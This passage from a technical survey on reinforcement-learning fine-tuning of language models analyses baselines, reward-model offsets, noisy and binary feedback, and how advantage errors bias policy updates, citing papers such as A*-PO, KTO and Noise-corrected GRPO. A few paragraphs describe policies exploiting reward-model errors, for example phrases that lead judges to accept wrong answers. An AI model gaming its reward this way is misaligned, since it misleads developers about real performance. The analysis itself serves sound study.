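which punishes large changes in probability more severely than the KL divergence does. With rewards of 0 and 1, a success rate of $p$ and a small $\lambda$, the weight of the extra penalty is about $p(1-p)/2$. It therefore remains even when the KL penalty almost disappears.

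The effect is large on hard prompts. If $p$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 0.05, a perfect fit with the exact constant would raise the success rate to more than 99.999% in one round. With the mean reward, the best fit would raise it to about 90%, and wrong answers would keep 11% of their old probability instead of almost none.

Being more cautious can help because $Z$ is hard to estimate. With 16 responses to the same prompt, the estimate of $\log Z$ is 0 if all of them fail, which happens in almost one group in five, and 17.2 if one succeeds. The corresponding term in Kimi's loss, $\bar r/\lambda$, rises only from 0 to 1.25. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training was stable with the mean reward. With the estimated $Z$, it was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger $\lambda$.

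They then compared the mean-reward loss with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a checker and 16 update steps per batch. Averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.6% at the best of three penalty weights, against 13.8% with GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 44.0%, against 32.2%. However, GSPO, which uses one importance ratio per response, also reached 44.0% with the larger model. A plain policy gradient that generated new responses for every step scored 18.5% with the smaller model, but took about 4.5 times as long per token. The regression's main benefit was reusing each batch without losing accuracy.

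Xu and colleagues also describe using the group to remove the constant. Bartoldson and colleagues (2025) estimate the constant as the group's average of all the other terms in the loss. The resulting loss is proportional to REBEL's squared error summed over every pair in the group, so it extends REBEL to groups of any size.

### A*-PO and OAPL

$V^*$ depends only on the reference policy, so developers can estimate it before training starts. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this in a method called A\*-PO. The reference policy writes $N$ responses to every prompt, and the estimate is

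$$\hat V^*(x) = \lambda_1 \log\Big(\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_i)/\lambda_1}\Big).$$

During training the current policy writes just one response per prompt, and the loss is

$$\Big(\lambda_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V^*(x)\big)\Big)^2.$$

In theory $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are equal, but the experiments used $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$. For a problem that the reference policy solves 20% of the time, the estimate with $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ is about 0.41, while the optimal value with $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ is 0.998. The method as run therefore does not regress towards the optimal advantage. It works because the current policy generates the responses, which makes $\hat V^*$ a valid baseline. With these settings, A\*-PO is close to a policy gradient with a weak KL penalty and a fixed baseline for each prompt.

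This reading also fits the tests of $\lambda_1$. Accuracy rose as Brantley and colleagues lowered $\lambda_1$ from infinity, where $\hat V^*$ is the reference policy's mean reward, towards 1/8. A policy that improves during training soon earns more than the reference policy did, so a baseline somewhat above the reference policy's mean is closer to the improved policy's value. Accuracy hardly improved with more than eight responses per prompt.

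They trained Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics with a checker. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | MATH-500 | Training time, hours | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO, 2 responses | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A\*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

A\*-PO was also the fastest method with the two smaller models, but its accuracy was about the same as the other methods'. The comparison puts GRPO at a disadvantage, because estimating the value from groups of two roughly doubles the noise within a prompt. The time saving is clearer than any gain in accuracy. With responses of up to 16,384 tokens, A\*-PO took 49 hours and averaged 21.6% on four competitions, while GRPO took 90 hours and averaged 21.0%.

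*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, changes the method again. Its algorithm, OAPL, uses an older copy of the policy to write groups of responses, and its loss measures the policy's change from that copy. OAPL estimates $V^*$ from each group and replaces the old copy with the current policy after a set number of steps. On three sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way, with a new copy every 50 steps, beat GRPO with importance ratios. On programming tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model matched DeepCoder, an open model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 responses instead of 650,000, even though the old copy was up to 400 updates behind. Checkers supplied the rewards in both experiments.

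OAPL trains stably, even though Xu and colleagues found that estimating the constant from a group made training collapse. This is probably because OAPL, like A\*-PO, uses a separate $\lambda_1$ for the estimate. A larger $\lambda_1$ moves the estimate towards the mean reward and makes it much less sensitive to a single success.

### What each loss has to estimate

The last column of the table shows the effect of an error that is the same for all responses to a prompt, such as a critic's overestimate of the prompt's value.

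| Loss | Measures change from | What must be estimated | Does a shared error cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | Previous policy | Advantages | Within a prompt, but it changes the prompt's weight |
| APA | Reference policy | Advantages, with a critic | On average, on the first step after each batch |
| REBEL | Previous policy | Nothing except the rewards | Yes, exactly |
| DRO | Reference policy | $V^*$, with a value network | No |
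| Kimi k1.5 | Previous policy | Mean reward of the group | On average, on the first step after each batch |
| A\*-PO | Reference policy | $V^*$, from reference responses | On average, on the first step after each batch |
| OAPL | Older copy of the policy | $V^*$, from the group | On average, on the first step after each new copy |

Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels the baseline exactly, but it also leaves many pairs with a difference of zero when a checker marks responses right or wrong. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, 82% of REBEL's pairs for that prompt have equal rewards. These pairs have no effect on the first step, and afterwards they only push the two responses' log-ratios toward being equal. Reward-model scores seldom tie, so nearly every pair scored that way is informative.

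## Feedback without a fixed zero, and feedback with errors

When people compare two responses to the same prompt, their choices show how much better one response is than the other, but not how good either of them is. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula that turns reward differences into preference probabilities, adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ changes nothing:

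$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_w)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_l)+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Annotators never compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, so the data do not determine this constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey that only reward differences are statistically identifiable. A trained reward model still gives every response a definite score, but the general level of its scores on a prompt comes from its initialization and how it generalizes, not from the annotators' choices. A score of 3 may therefore be good on one prompt and poor on another. A difference of 1 between two responses to the same prompt, however, always predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scored one is preferred. Checkers avoid the problem because a reward of 0 means a wrong answer on every prompt.

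Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the best policy under a KL penalty, but it does affect how well different baselines work.

### What each baseline does with the constant

Suppose a reward model gives a good answer to a coding prompt a score of 5 and a bad one a score of 3, and gives a good answer to a factual question a score of 1 and a bad one a score of $-1$. The good answer scores 2 points higher than the bad one in both cases.

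| Response | Score | Advantage, prompt's own mean | Advantage, batch mean | Kept by a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good code | 5 | $+1$ | $+3$ | Yes |
| Bad code | 3 | $-1$ | $+1$ | Yes |
| Good factual answer | 1 | $+1$ | $-1$ | No |
| Bad factual answer | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-3$ | No |

A baseline made from other responses to the same prompt contains the same constant $c(x)$ as the reward, so subtracting the baseline removes the constant exactly. A critic can also remove it, because $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, but the critic has to learn the constant first and may get it wrong on unfamiliar prompts.

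With a batch-wide mean, the difference between the prompts' constants stays in the advantages. The expected gradient is still correct, but single updates can point the wrong way, as they do here for the bad code and the good factual answer. As in the earlier batch-mean calculation, the noise is proportional to the reward's variance plus the baseline's squared error. Here that is $1 + 4$, five times the noise with each prompt's own mean. The shrinkage baseline partly avoids this problem because it gives the batch mean less weight when prompts differ widely.

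A global filter threshold does more damage because its errors don't average out. If the current policy wrote the responses, imitating every response with a score above $\tau$ follows the gradient of $\Pr(r > \tau)$. In the example, this probability is 1 for the coding prompt and 0 for the factual question whatever the policy does, so on average the policy learns nothing from either prompt. If the responses come from a fixed dataset, the policy learns to imitate the bad code and never trains on the good factual answer. RAFT avoids this problem by keeping the best response to each prompt, and A-LoL avoids it by comparing each response with a predicted value for its prompt.

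### A reward model that scores against expectation

Large differences between prompts occur in practice. Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, trained a reward model on comparisons from 61 kinds of task and found that average scores clearly differed between tasks, with code generation scoring higher than question answering. They worried that a policy might answer ordinary questions in the style of code answers to get higher scores. A constant that depends only on the prompt can't cause this on average, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. It could happen if the reward model also gave higher scores to code-like answers to ordinary questions, but that would be an error that depends on the response.

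Their Advantage Model subtracts a learned estimate of the policy's expected reward from the score. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(a(x,y_c)-a(x,y_r)\big) - \log\sigma\big(m-a(x,y_c)\big) - \log\sigma\big(m+a(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $a$ is the model's score and $m = 2.5$ is a margin. The first term is the usual ranking loss, which ignores any shared constant. The other two discourage extreme scores and also settle the constant. For a given gap between the two scores, their sum is smallest when one score lies as far above zero as the other lies below it. The loss therefore pulls the zero towards the midpoint between the preferred and the rejected response. This midpoint matches the policy's expected reward only if the annotated responses are typical of what the policy writes.

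On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the Advantage Model ranked 69.4% of pairs correctly and the ordinary reward model 69.3%. The Advantage Model's calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates, was 3.5%, compared with 4.7% for the reward model. The average and spread of its scores also varied less from task to task.

The researchers then trained a 176-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps of PPO with each scoring model and used GPT-4 to compare each policy's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. On general prompts, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model won 12.7% of comparisons and lost 12.6%, while the one trained with the Advantage Model won 14.9% and lost 10.4%. On prompts chosen to detect forgetting, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model won 16.9% and lost 29.3%, while the one trained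 with the Advantage Model won 9.7% and lost 8.4%. Normalizing the ordinary reward model's scores with a moving average did not stabilize training, as expected, because it applies the same correction to every prompt.

Removing the constant may not explain all of the improvement. PPO's critic should already remove much of the constant, and the margin terms also limit extreme scores, which makes the reward harder to exploit.

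### Contrastive rewards

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract the constant later. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the supervised model generate up to five responses to each prompt before training, and scored them with the reward model. During PPO, they subtracted the mean score for that prompt from the reward of each new response. This mean is a fixed baseline for each prompt and contains $c(x)$, so subtracting it cancels the constant.

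They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama with contrastive rewards and compared it with one trained with ordinary PPO on about 100 prompts per task. Three human annotators decided whenever GPT-4 gave no consistent preference. Contrastive rewards won 48.0% of comparisons and lost 29.5% on helpfulness, and won 32.4% and lost 14.7% on harmlessness. With one stored response per prompt instead of five, the lead on helpfulness fell from 18.5 points to 2.9. Early in training, when the policy still resembles the supervised model, subtracting the reward of a single stored response doubles the variance within a prompt, while subtracting the mean of five increases it by only a fifth.

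The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, however. To restore the original scale, the system multiplies each contrastive reward by the running mean of the original rewards divided by the running mean of the contrastive ones. This changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. It also makes the result depend on the arbitrary zero again, because adding 10 to every original reward would leave the contrastive rewards unchanged but greatly change the multiplier.

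Shen and colleagues also found larger improvements on prompts where the supervised model's responses scored low, which they call challenging. Some of these prompts may simply have had a low constant.

### Single approvals and disapprovals

When feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, there is no second response to cancel the constant, so the method needs another reference for what counts as good.

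Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took theirs from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO uses an implied reward $r_\theta$, which measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference policy does. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For the best policy under a KL penalty, this equals the true reward divided by the penalty's weight, minus a constant for each prompt. KTO raises $\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$ for approved responses and $\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))$ for disapproved ones, with a separate weight for each group. The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly these values level off. The reference point, as *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it, is

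$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big],$$

which is the value function for the implied reward.

The reference point does a different job from a baseline, though. With $u = \beta(r_\theta - z_0)$ and $z_0$ held fixed, the gradient for an example is

$$\pm\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

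The label alone determines the sign of the update, while the reference point $z_0$ affects its size through the factor $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. This factor is 0.25 when the implied reward equals $z_0$ and falls to 0.018 when $u$ is 4 or $-4$. An error in a baseline averages out over the policy's own responses, but an error in $z_0$ changes which examples the policy learns from most.

Calculating $z_0$ properly would require new responses from the policy. KTO instead uses mismatched outputs from the training batch, as *SLIME* (2026) describes. It pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. The estimate is biased because the policy did not write these responses for these prompts. Suppose training has raised the probability of the right answer to a prompt from 20% to 60%, and so halved the probability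 of everything else. The true reference point is

$$0.6\log 3 + 0.4\log 0.5 = 0.38.$$

A mismatched response belongs to "everything else", so its implied reward is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, and KTO would use zero. The whole batch also shares one estimate, so it can't remove differences between prompts.

Despite this, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even with up to 90% fewer approved examples. A simpler test in the same paper may be more informative about the zero. An offline version of PPO, with a reward of $+1$ for every preferred response and $-1$ for every rejected one, did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Each prompt had one response of each kind, so its rewards already averaged zero.

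### The reward shift in binary classifier optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the labels as a classification problem. The implied reward, multiplied by the penalty weight, predicts whether a response got a thumbs-up. They prove that the classifier's loss is always at least as large as DPO's loss on the corresponding pairs, so pushing it down also pushes down a ceiling on DPO's loss. Subtracting a shift $\delta$ from every reward brings the two losses closer together. For an approved response with reward $r_w$ and a disapproved one with reward $r_l$, the classifier's loss is the logarithm of

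$$\big(1+e^{-(r_w-\delta)}\big)\big(1+e^{r_l-\delta}\big) = 1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)} + \underbrace{e^{-(r_w-\delta)}+e^{r_l-\delta}}_{\text{excess}}.$$

Without the excess, this would be exactly DPO's loss. The excess is smallest when the shift $\delta$ is the midpoint of the two rewards. With rewards of 5 and 3, the excess is 20.1 with no shift and 0.74 with $\delta = 4$. With rewards of 1 and $-1$, it is 0.74 with no shift.

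Real thumbs-up data have no pairs, so Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ halfway between the average reward of all approved responses and that of all disapproved ones, and smooth it with a moving average. Like KTO's reference point, this removes an offset shared by all prompts but not the differences between prompts. DRO, covered in the previous section, accounts for those differences by learning a value for each prompt.

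On two datasets of paired responses, with GPT-4 as judge, the plain classifier did worse than DPO. With the shift added, the classifier roughly matched DPO, and did better in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

Another problem arises when approvals and disapprovals come from different prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from coding prompts, so a label may depend more on the prompt than on the response. The method trains a small classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone, then multiplies the loss of each disapproved response by the predicted odds of approval. If the predicted chance of approval is 20%, the weight is 0.25. The tests of this correction simulated user feedback by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down.

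### Random errors in the reward

Lambert notes that preference data is often noisier than instruction-tuning data. Occasional random slips by annotators mostly shrink reward differences. If the true difference between two responses is 2, careful annotators prefer the better one 88% of the time. If they press the wrong button 10% of the time, the rate falls to 80%, and a reward model that matches that rate learns a difference of 1.4. A true difference of 4 shrinks to 2.0. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but it understates large differences the most.

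The effect on the policy is easiest to calculate for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $e_1$ be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong response gets a reward of 1, and $e_2$ the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct one gets 0. If these rates are the same for all responses to a prompt, a response with true reward $r^*$ has an expected observed reward of

$$e_1 + (1 - e_1 - e_2)\, r^*.$$

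The first term is a constant, which a baseline removes. The second multiplies the expected gradient by $1-e_1-e_2$, so error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 reduce it to 70% of its size without changing its direction. The noise in the gradient estimate does not shrink by the same factor, so matching the relative precision of error-free feedback takes about twice as many responses on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and about 3.2 times as many on one that it solves 10% of the time.

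Shen and colleagues derive the same factor for contrastive rewards and credit their method with reducing the influence of unreliable prompts. But the errors produce this factor even without any subtraction.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a distortion, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove. The errors change the standard deviation as well as the mean, so the factor becomes

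$$(1-e_1-e_2)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the observed ones. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the remaining share of the gradient in large groups is:

| True success rate | Mean-centred advantages | Normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

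When rewards are clean, normalising gives a prompt with a 1% success rate five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. With these errors it gets only 1.6 times the weight, so the noise happens to undo much of the reweighting that the Dr. GRPO paper criticises.

Errors can still badly distort the advantages in a single group. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that one false success does the most harm in an unbalanced group. By the paper's formula, if the only success in a group of eight is false, the errors in the eight normalised advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 3.5 if it is one of four apparent successes. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the total would be 1.75 in both groups, so normalising causes the entire difference. The paper's remedy gives unbalanced groups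 less weight, and none if the success rate is below the assumed error rate. This also discards rare genuine successes on hard problems.

In one experiment that flipped 20% of a checker's rewards, GRPO learned nothing in its first 100 steps, while the proposed method kept improving. Flipping 20% of the rewards leaves 60% of the mean-centred gradient, so it should slow learning but not stop it. In longer runs by El Mansouri and colleagues, GRPO scored 75.7% on GSM8K with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, compared with 78.4% with clean rewards.

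### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can replace each observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_1}{1-e_1-e_2},$$

whose expected value is the true reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates by testing each reward model on 20% of the problems, using correct solutions and versions with deliberately introduced mistakes. For one mathematics reward model, the false-positive rate was 2% and the false-negative rate 39%. They had converted its continuous scores to 0 or 1 with a threshold of zero. If the scores come from training on comparisons, that threshold is arbitrary, so part of the measured error may come from its position.

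With Dr. GRPO and this reward model, the correction raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 52.5% to 59.2%. The three other combinations of model and reward model improved by 2.3 to 4.5 points. On programming problems, where the reward model marked 53% of wrong solutions as correct, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

Removing bias probably did not produce these gains. Subtracting the group mean already removes $e_1$, and the experiments used the same error rates for all prompts, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by a constant. The AdamW optimiser cancels most of this constant. The main remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty relative to the reward, which a developer could get by changing one setting. In a test with artificial errors, the Llama model scored 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with clean ones. The correction can at best recover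 the clean gradient, so the clean run was probably not well tuned.

For normalised GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction completely, so El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards and divide by that instead. On GSM8K, a small Qwen3 model scored 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with corrected rewards alone and 79.1% with both changes. By their own algebra, the first two runs use identical advantages, so the 3.7-point drop between them must be chance, though they take it as evidence that both changes are necessary. The full method's 2.7-point gain over the uncorrected run is smaller than that drop.

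### Errors that depend on the response

The analysis so far assumes that all correct responses, and all wrong ones, are equally likely to get the wrong reward. A systematic preference for some feature of the response breaks this assumption. Write the score as the true reward plus an error, $R = r^* + \epsilon(x,y)$. With the exact value function as baseline, the advantage becomes

$$A^*(x,y) + \epsilon(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\epsilon(x,y')\big].$$

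Subtracting the baseline removes the reward model's average error on a prompt but not the differences in error between responses. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token. A 100-token answer with a true reward of 1 gets a score of 2, and a 300-token answer with a true reward of 0 gets a score of 3. Their mean is 2.5, so the better answer has an advantage of $-0.5$ and the worse one $+0.5$. Another baseline could not reverse their order, because it would also subtract the same number from both scores. Sampling more responses gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong gradient.

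Subtracting 0.01 points per token from the score would change the reward rather than act as a baseline, because the amount subtracted depends on the response being judged. It would help only if the developer knew what form the error takes.

Such errors can also grow during training. El Mansouri and colleagues cite evidence that phrases like "Let's solve this step by step" can lead language-model judges to accept wrong solutions. A policy that learns to use such phrases raises the false-positive rate, so rates measured before training no longer apply.

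### Accurate rewards that barely differ

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced this to reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the responses that the policy is likely to write. It is not the variance of the gradient estimate, which baselines are meant to reduce. Low reward variance means that there is little to learn from. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the connection in one line:

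$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[(R-V)\,s]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2},$$

where $s$ is the score function. If the scores hardly differ, the true gradient is short, and since a baseline shifts all the scores for a prompt equally, it can't lengthen it.

Razin and colleagues also rule out the possibility that the gradient starts small and then grows quickly. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every response, they prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can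 be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and squeezing the scores together lowers their variance without changing their order.

Their experiments used a strong reward model in place of human judgement. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO, using this "true" reward, five reward models trained on its preferences, and a squeezed version of the true reward that kept every ranking. All scores were on the same overall scale.

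| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's own responses ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. Across the rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Only a handful of rewards were tested, and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about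 reward models in general.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors. RLOO's leave-one-out baseline did not prevent this. In another experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate model had the highest reward variance for every policy. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but without a matching rise in the true reward.

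## How an error in the advantage changes the policy update

A reward error shared by all responses to a prompt only makes training noisier, but one that differs between responses can also push the policy in the wrong direction. The same is true of errors from other sources, such as a poorly trained critic.

### State-only and action-dependent errors

Let the state $h$ be the prompt plus whatever the policy has already written, and let the action $a$ be either the next token or the complete response, depending on the method. Averaged over everything random that follows the action, the error of an estimated advantage $\hat A$ splits into

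$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid h,a] - A(h,a) = c(h) + e(h,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[e(h,a)] = 0.$$

The state-only error $c(h)$ is the average error over the actions the policy might take. The action-dependent error $e(h,a)$ is how far a particular action's error differs from that average. With $s$ for the score function of the action, the expected update at $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\, s] = \mathbb{E}[A\, s] + c(h)\,\mathbb{E}[s] + \mathbb{E}[e(h,a)\, s].$$

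The score function averages to zero, so the term with $c(h)$ disappears and a state-only error leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Such an error does change the variance, and can lower it if it moves the baseline closer to the optimal $b^*$. The term with $e(h,a)$ biases the gradient, and larger batches reduce the noise but not this bias. For a fixed $e$, the term equals $\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[e(h,a)]$, so the error acts as an extra reward and training favours overrated actions.

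Apart from errors in the reward itself, a leave-one-out baseline or a critic used with $\lambda = 1$ produces only state-only errors. For GAE with a lower $\lambda$, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, derive the average error at token $t$. If $u_t$ is the critic's prediction minus the true value just before that token, the error is

$$-u_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{j-1}\,\mathbb{E}[u_{t+j} \mid h,a].$$

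The term $-u_t$ depends only on the state, but the sum can depend on the token. It can do so even when the critic is wrong by the same amount $u$ everywhere, because the formula then reduces to $-u\lambda^{T-t}$, which depends on how much text follows. Suppose the critic is always 0.2 too low and $\lambda = 0.95$. A token that ends the response gets an extra advantage of 0.2, while a token followed by 100 more gets only 0.001. The policy therefore learns to stop early, as it did when PPO collapsed on long reasoning.

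### One baseline error in five update rules

Suppose a policy gives two responses to a prompt with equal probability, and their rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. The true value is 0.5, but the estimated baseline is 0.7. Both advantages are 0.2 too low, so the error is state-only. The table shows what each method computes for the better and the worse response, with a penalty weight of 0.1 for the regression methods.

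| Method | Quantity | Exact baseline | Baseline of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Advantages | $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ | $-0.1$ and $-0.3$ |
| Positive-only filter | Weights | 0.1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| AWR | Weights | 2.72 and 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.05 |
| APA | Target changes in log-probability | $+1$ and $-1$ | $-1$ and $-3$ |
| REBEL | Target change in log-odds | 2 | 2 |

For the policy gradient, suppose the only parameter is the log-odds of the better response, so the score function is 0.5 for the better response and $-0.5$ for the worse one. With the exact baseline, either response gives a gradient of 0.05. With the wrong baseline, the better response gives $-0.05$ and the worse one gives 0.15. An update on the better response now makes that response less probable, but the average gradient is still 0.05. The variance rises from zero to 0.01, so with 100 responses the standard error is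 0.01, a fifth of the true gradient.

The positive-only filter drops both responses, including the better one, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the baseline were 0.3, the filter would keep both. Keeping both does not harm the expected gradient when the current policy generated them, but with a fixed dataset the policy would also learn to imitate the worse response.

AWR preserves the ratio between the two responses' weights but divides both by 7.4, so the prompt influences the update much less than one with an accurate baseline would.

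In APA, the error shifts both target log-probabilities by $-0.2/0.1 = -2$, which divides the target probabilities by about 7.4, to 18% and 2%. If the policy could write other responses, it could meet these targets only by giving those other responses the remaining 79%, even though nobody has scored them. If only these two responses were possible, the closest fit would give the better one 97%, compared with 83% for the exact baseline and 88% for the best policy under the penalty. The shift still averages out on the first step after each batch, so the error does harm when the policy closely fits old or fixed responses.

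REBEL's target gives the better response 88% whatever the baseline is.

### Clipping, normalisation and response length

An error that depends only on the state cancels because its effects on different responses balance, but clipping can upset this balance. On the first gradient step after each batch is collected, all importance ratios are 1 and clipping has no effect. On later steps, clipping can remove the gradient from one response while leaving it on another. Zhu and colleagues note in their description of APA that clipping biases PPO's estimator.

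Suppose a policy gives a good response, with a reward of 0.9, 20% of the time, and an ordinary one, with a reward of 0.4, the other 80%. The value is again 0.5, and PPO clips at a 20% relative change in probability in either direction. With the exact baseline, the good response's positive advantage stops raising its probability at 24%. The ordinary response has a negative advantage, so training keeps lowering its probability until it reaches 64%, which leaves 36% for the good response. With a baseline of 0.3, both advantages are positive. Once the good response reaches 24%, training can only raise the probability of the ordinary one, so the good response stays at 24%. With a baseline of 0.7, the good response could still reach 36%, so in this example only a baseline that is too low does harm.

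If every baseline in the batch were 0.2 too high, normalising the advantages over the batch would make those of the better responses positive again. Suppose instead that the true advantages are $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ on every prompt, but half the baselines are 0.2 too high and half are 0.2 too low. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove these errors, which raise the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.22. Dividing by the standard deviation then shrinks the expected gradient to 45% of what it would be with exact baselines. All prompts share the same divisor, so this acts like a lower learning rate and doesn't change the expected gradient's direction.

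Dividing each response's loss by its length $\ell$ does more damage, because it turns a state-only error into a bias even on the first step:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{\ell}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{\ell}\big].$$

If the baseline is too high, $c$ is negative and training favours longer responses. If it is too low, training favours shorter ones.

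### The improvement that an inaccurate estimate can guarantee

In the same paper, from October 2026, Ren and colleagues prove a bound on how much a policy improves when its advantages contain errors. They study agents that alternate between writing a complete output, such as a search query, and receiving feedback from their environment. Each output is a turn, and there are $T+1$ turns. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$, the estimated gain is

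$$\hat S = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{T} (\rho_t - 1)\,\hat A_t,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio of the complete turn. The actual gain in expected reward is at least

$$\hat S \;-\; 2A_{\max}T(T+1)\,\alpha^2 \;-\; 2\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T}\epsilon_t.$$

$A_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of the true advantages. The step size $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, or the share of probability that the update moves from some outputs to others. $\epsilon_t$ is the largest possible error in an advantage at turn $t$ after subtracting a part that depends only on the state. The guaranteed gain therefore falls by twice the step size times this action-dependent error, summed over turns, while errors that depend only on the state do not reduce it. For a single response, $T = 0$ and the bound is $\hat S - 2\alpha\epsilon$.

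Larger steps make the same error costlier because the errors average zero only under the old policy. In a given state, the estimated gain differs from the true one by

$$\sum_a \big[\pi'(a \mid h) - \pi(a \mid h)\big]\,e(h,a).$$

An update that moves probability towards overrated actions makes this sum positive, and moving twice as much probability in the same direction doubles it. For a single response, the estimated gain doubles too, so a smaller step limits the damage but can't correct a wrong direction. With several turns, the $\alpha^2$ term adds a penalty that grows faster than the step, because the new policy reaches states that the old one rarely visited.

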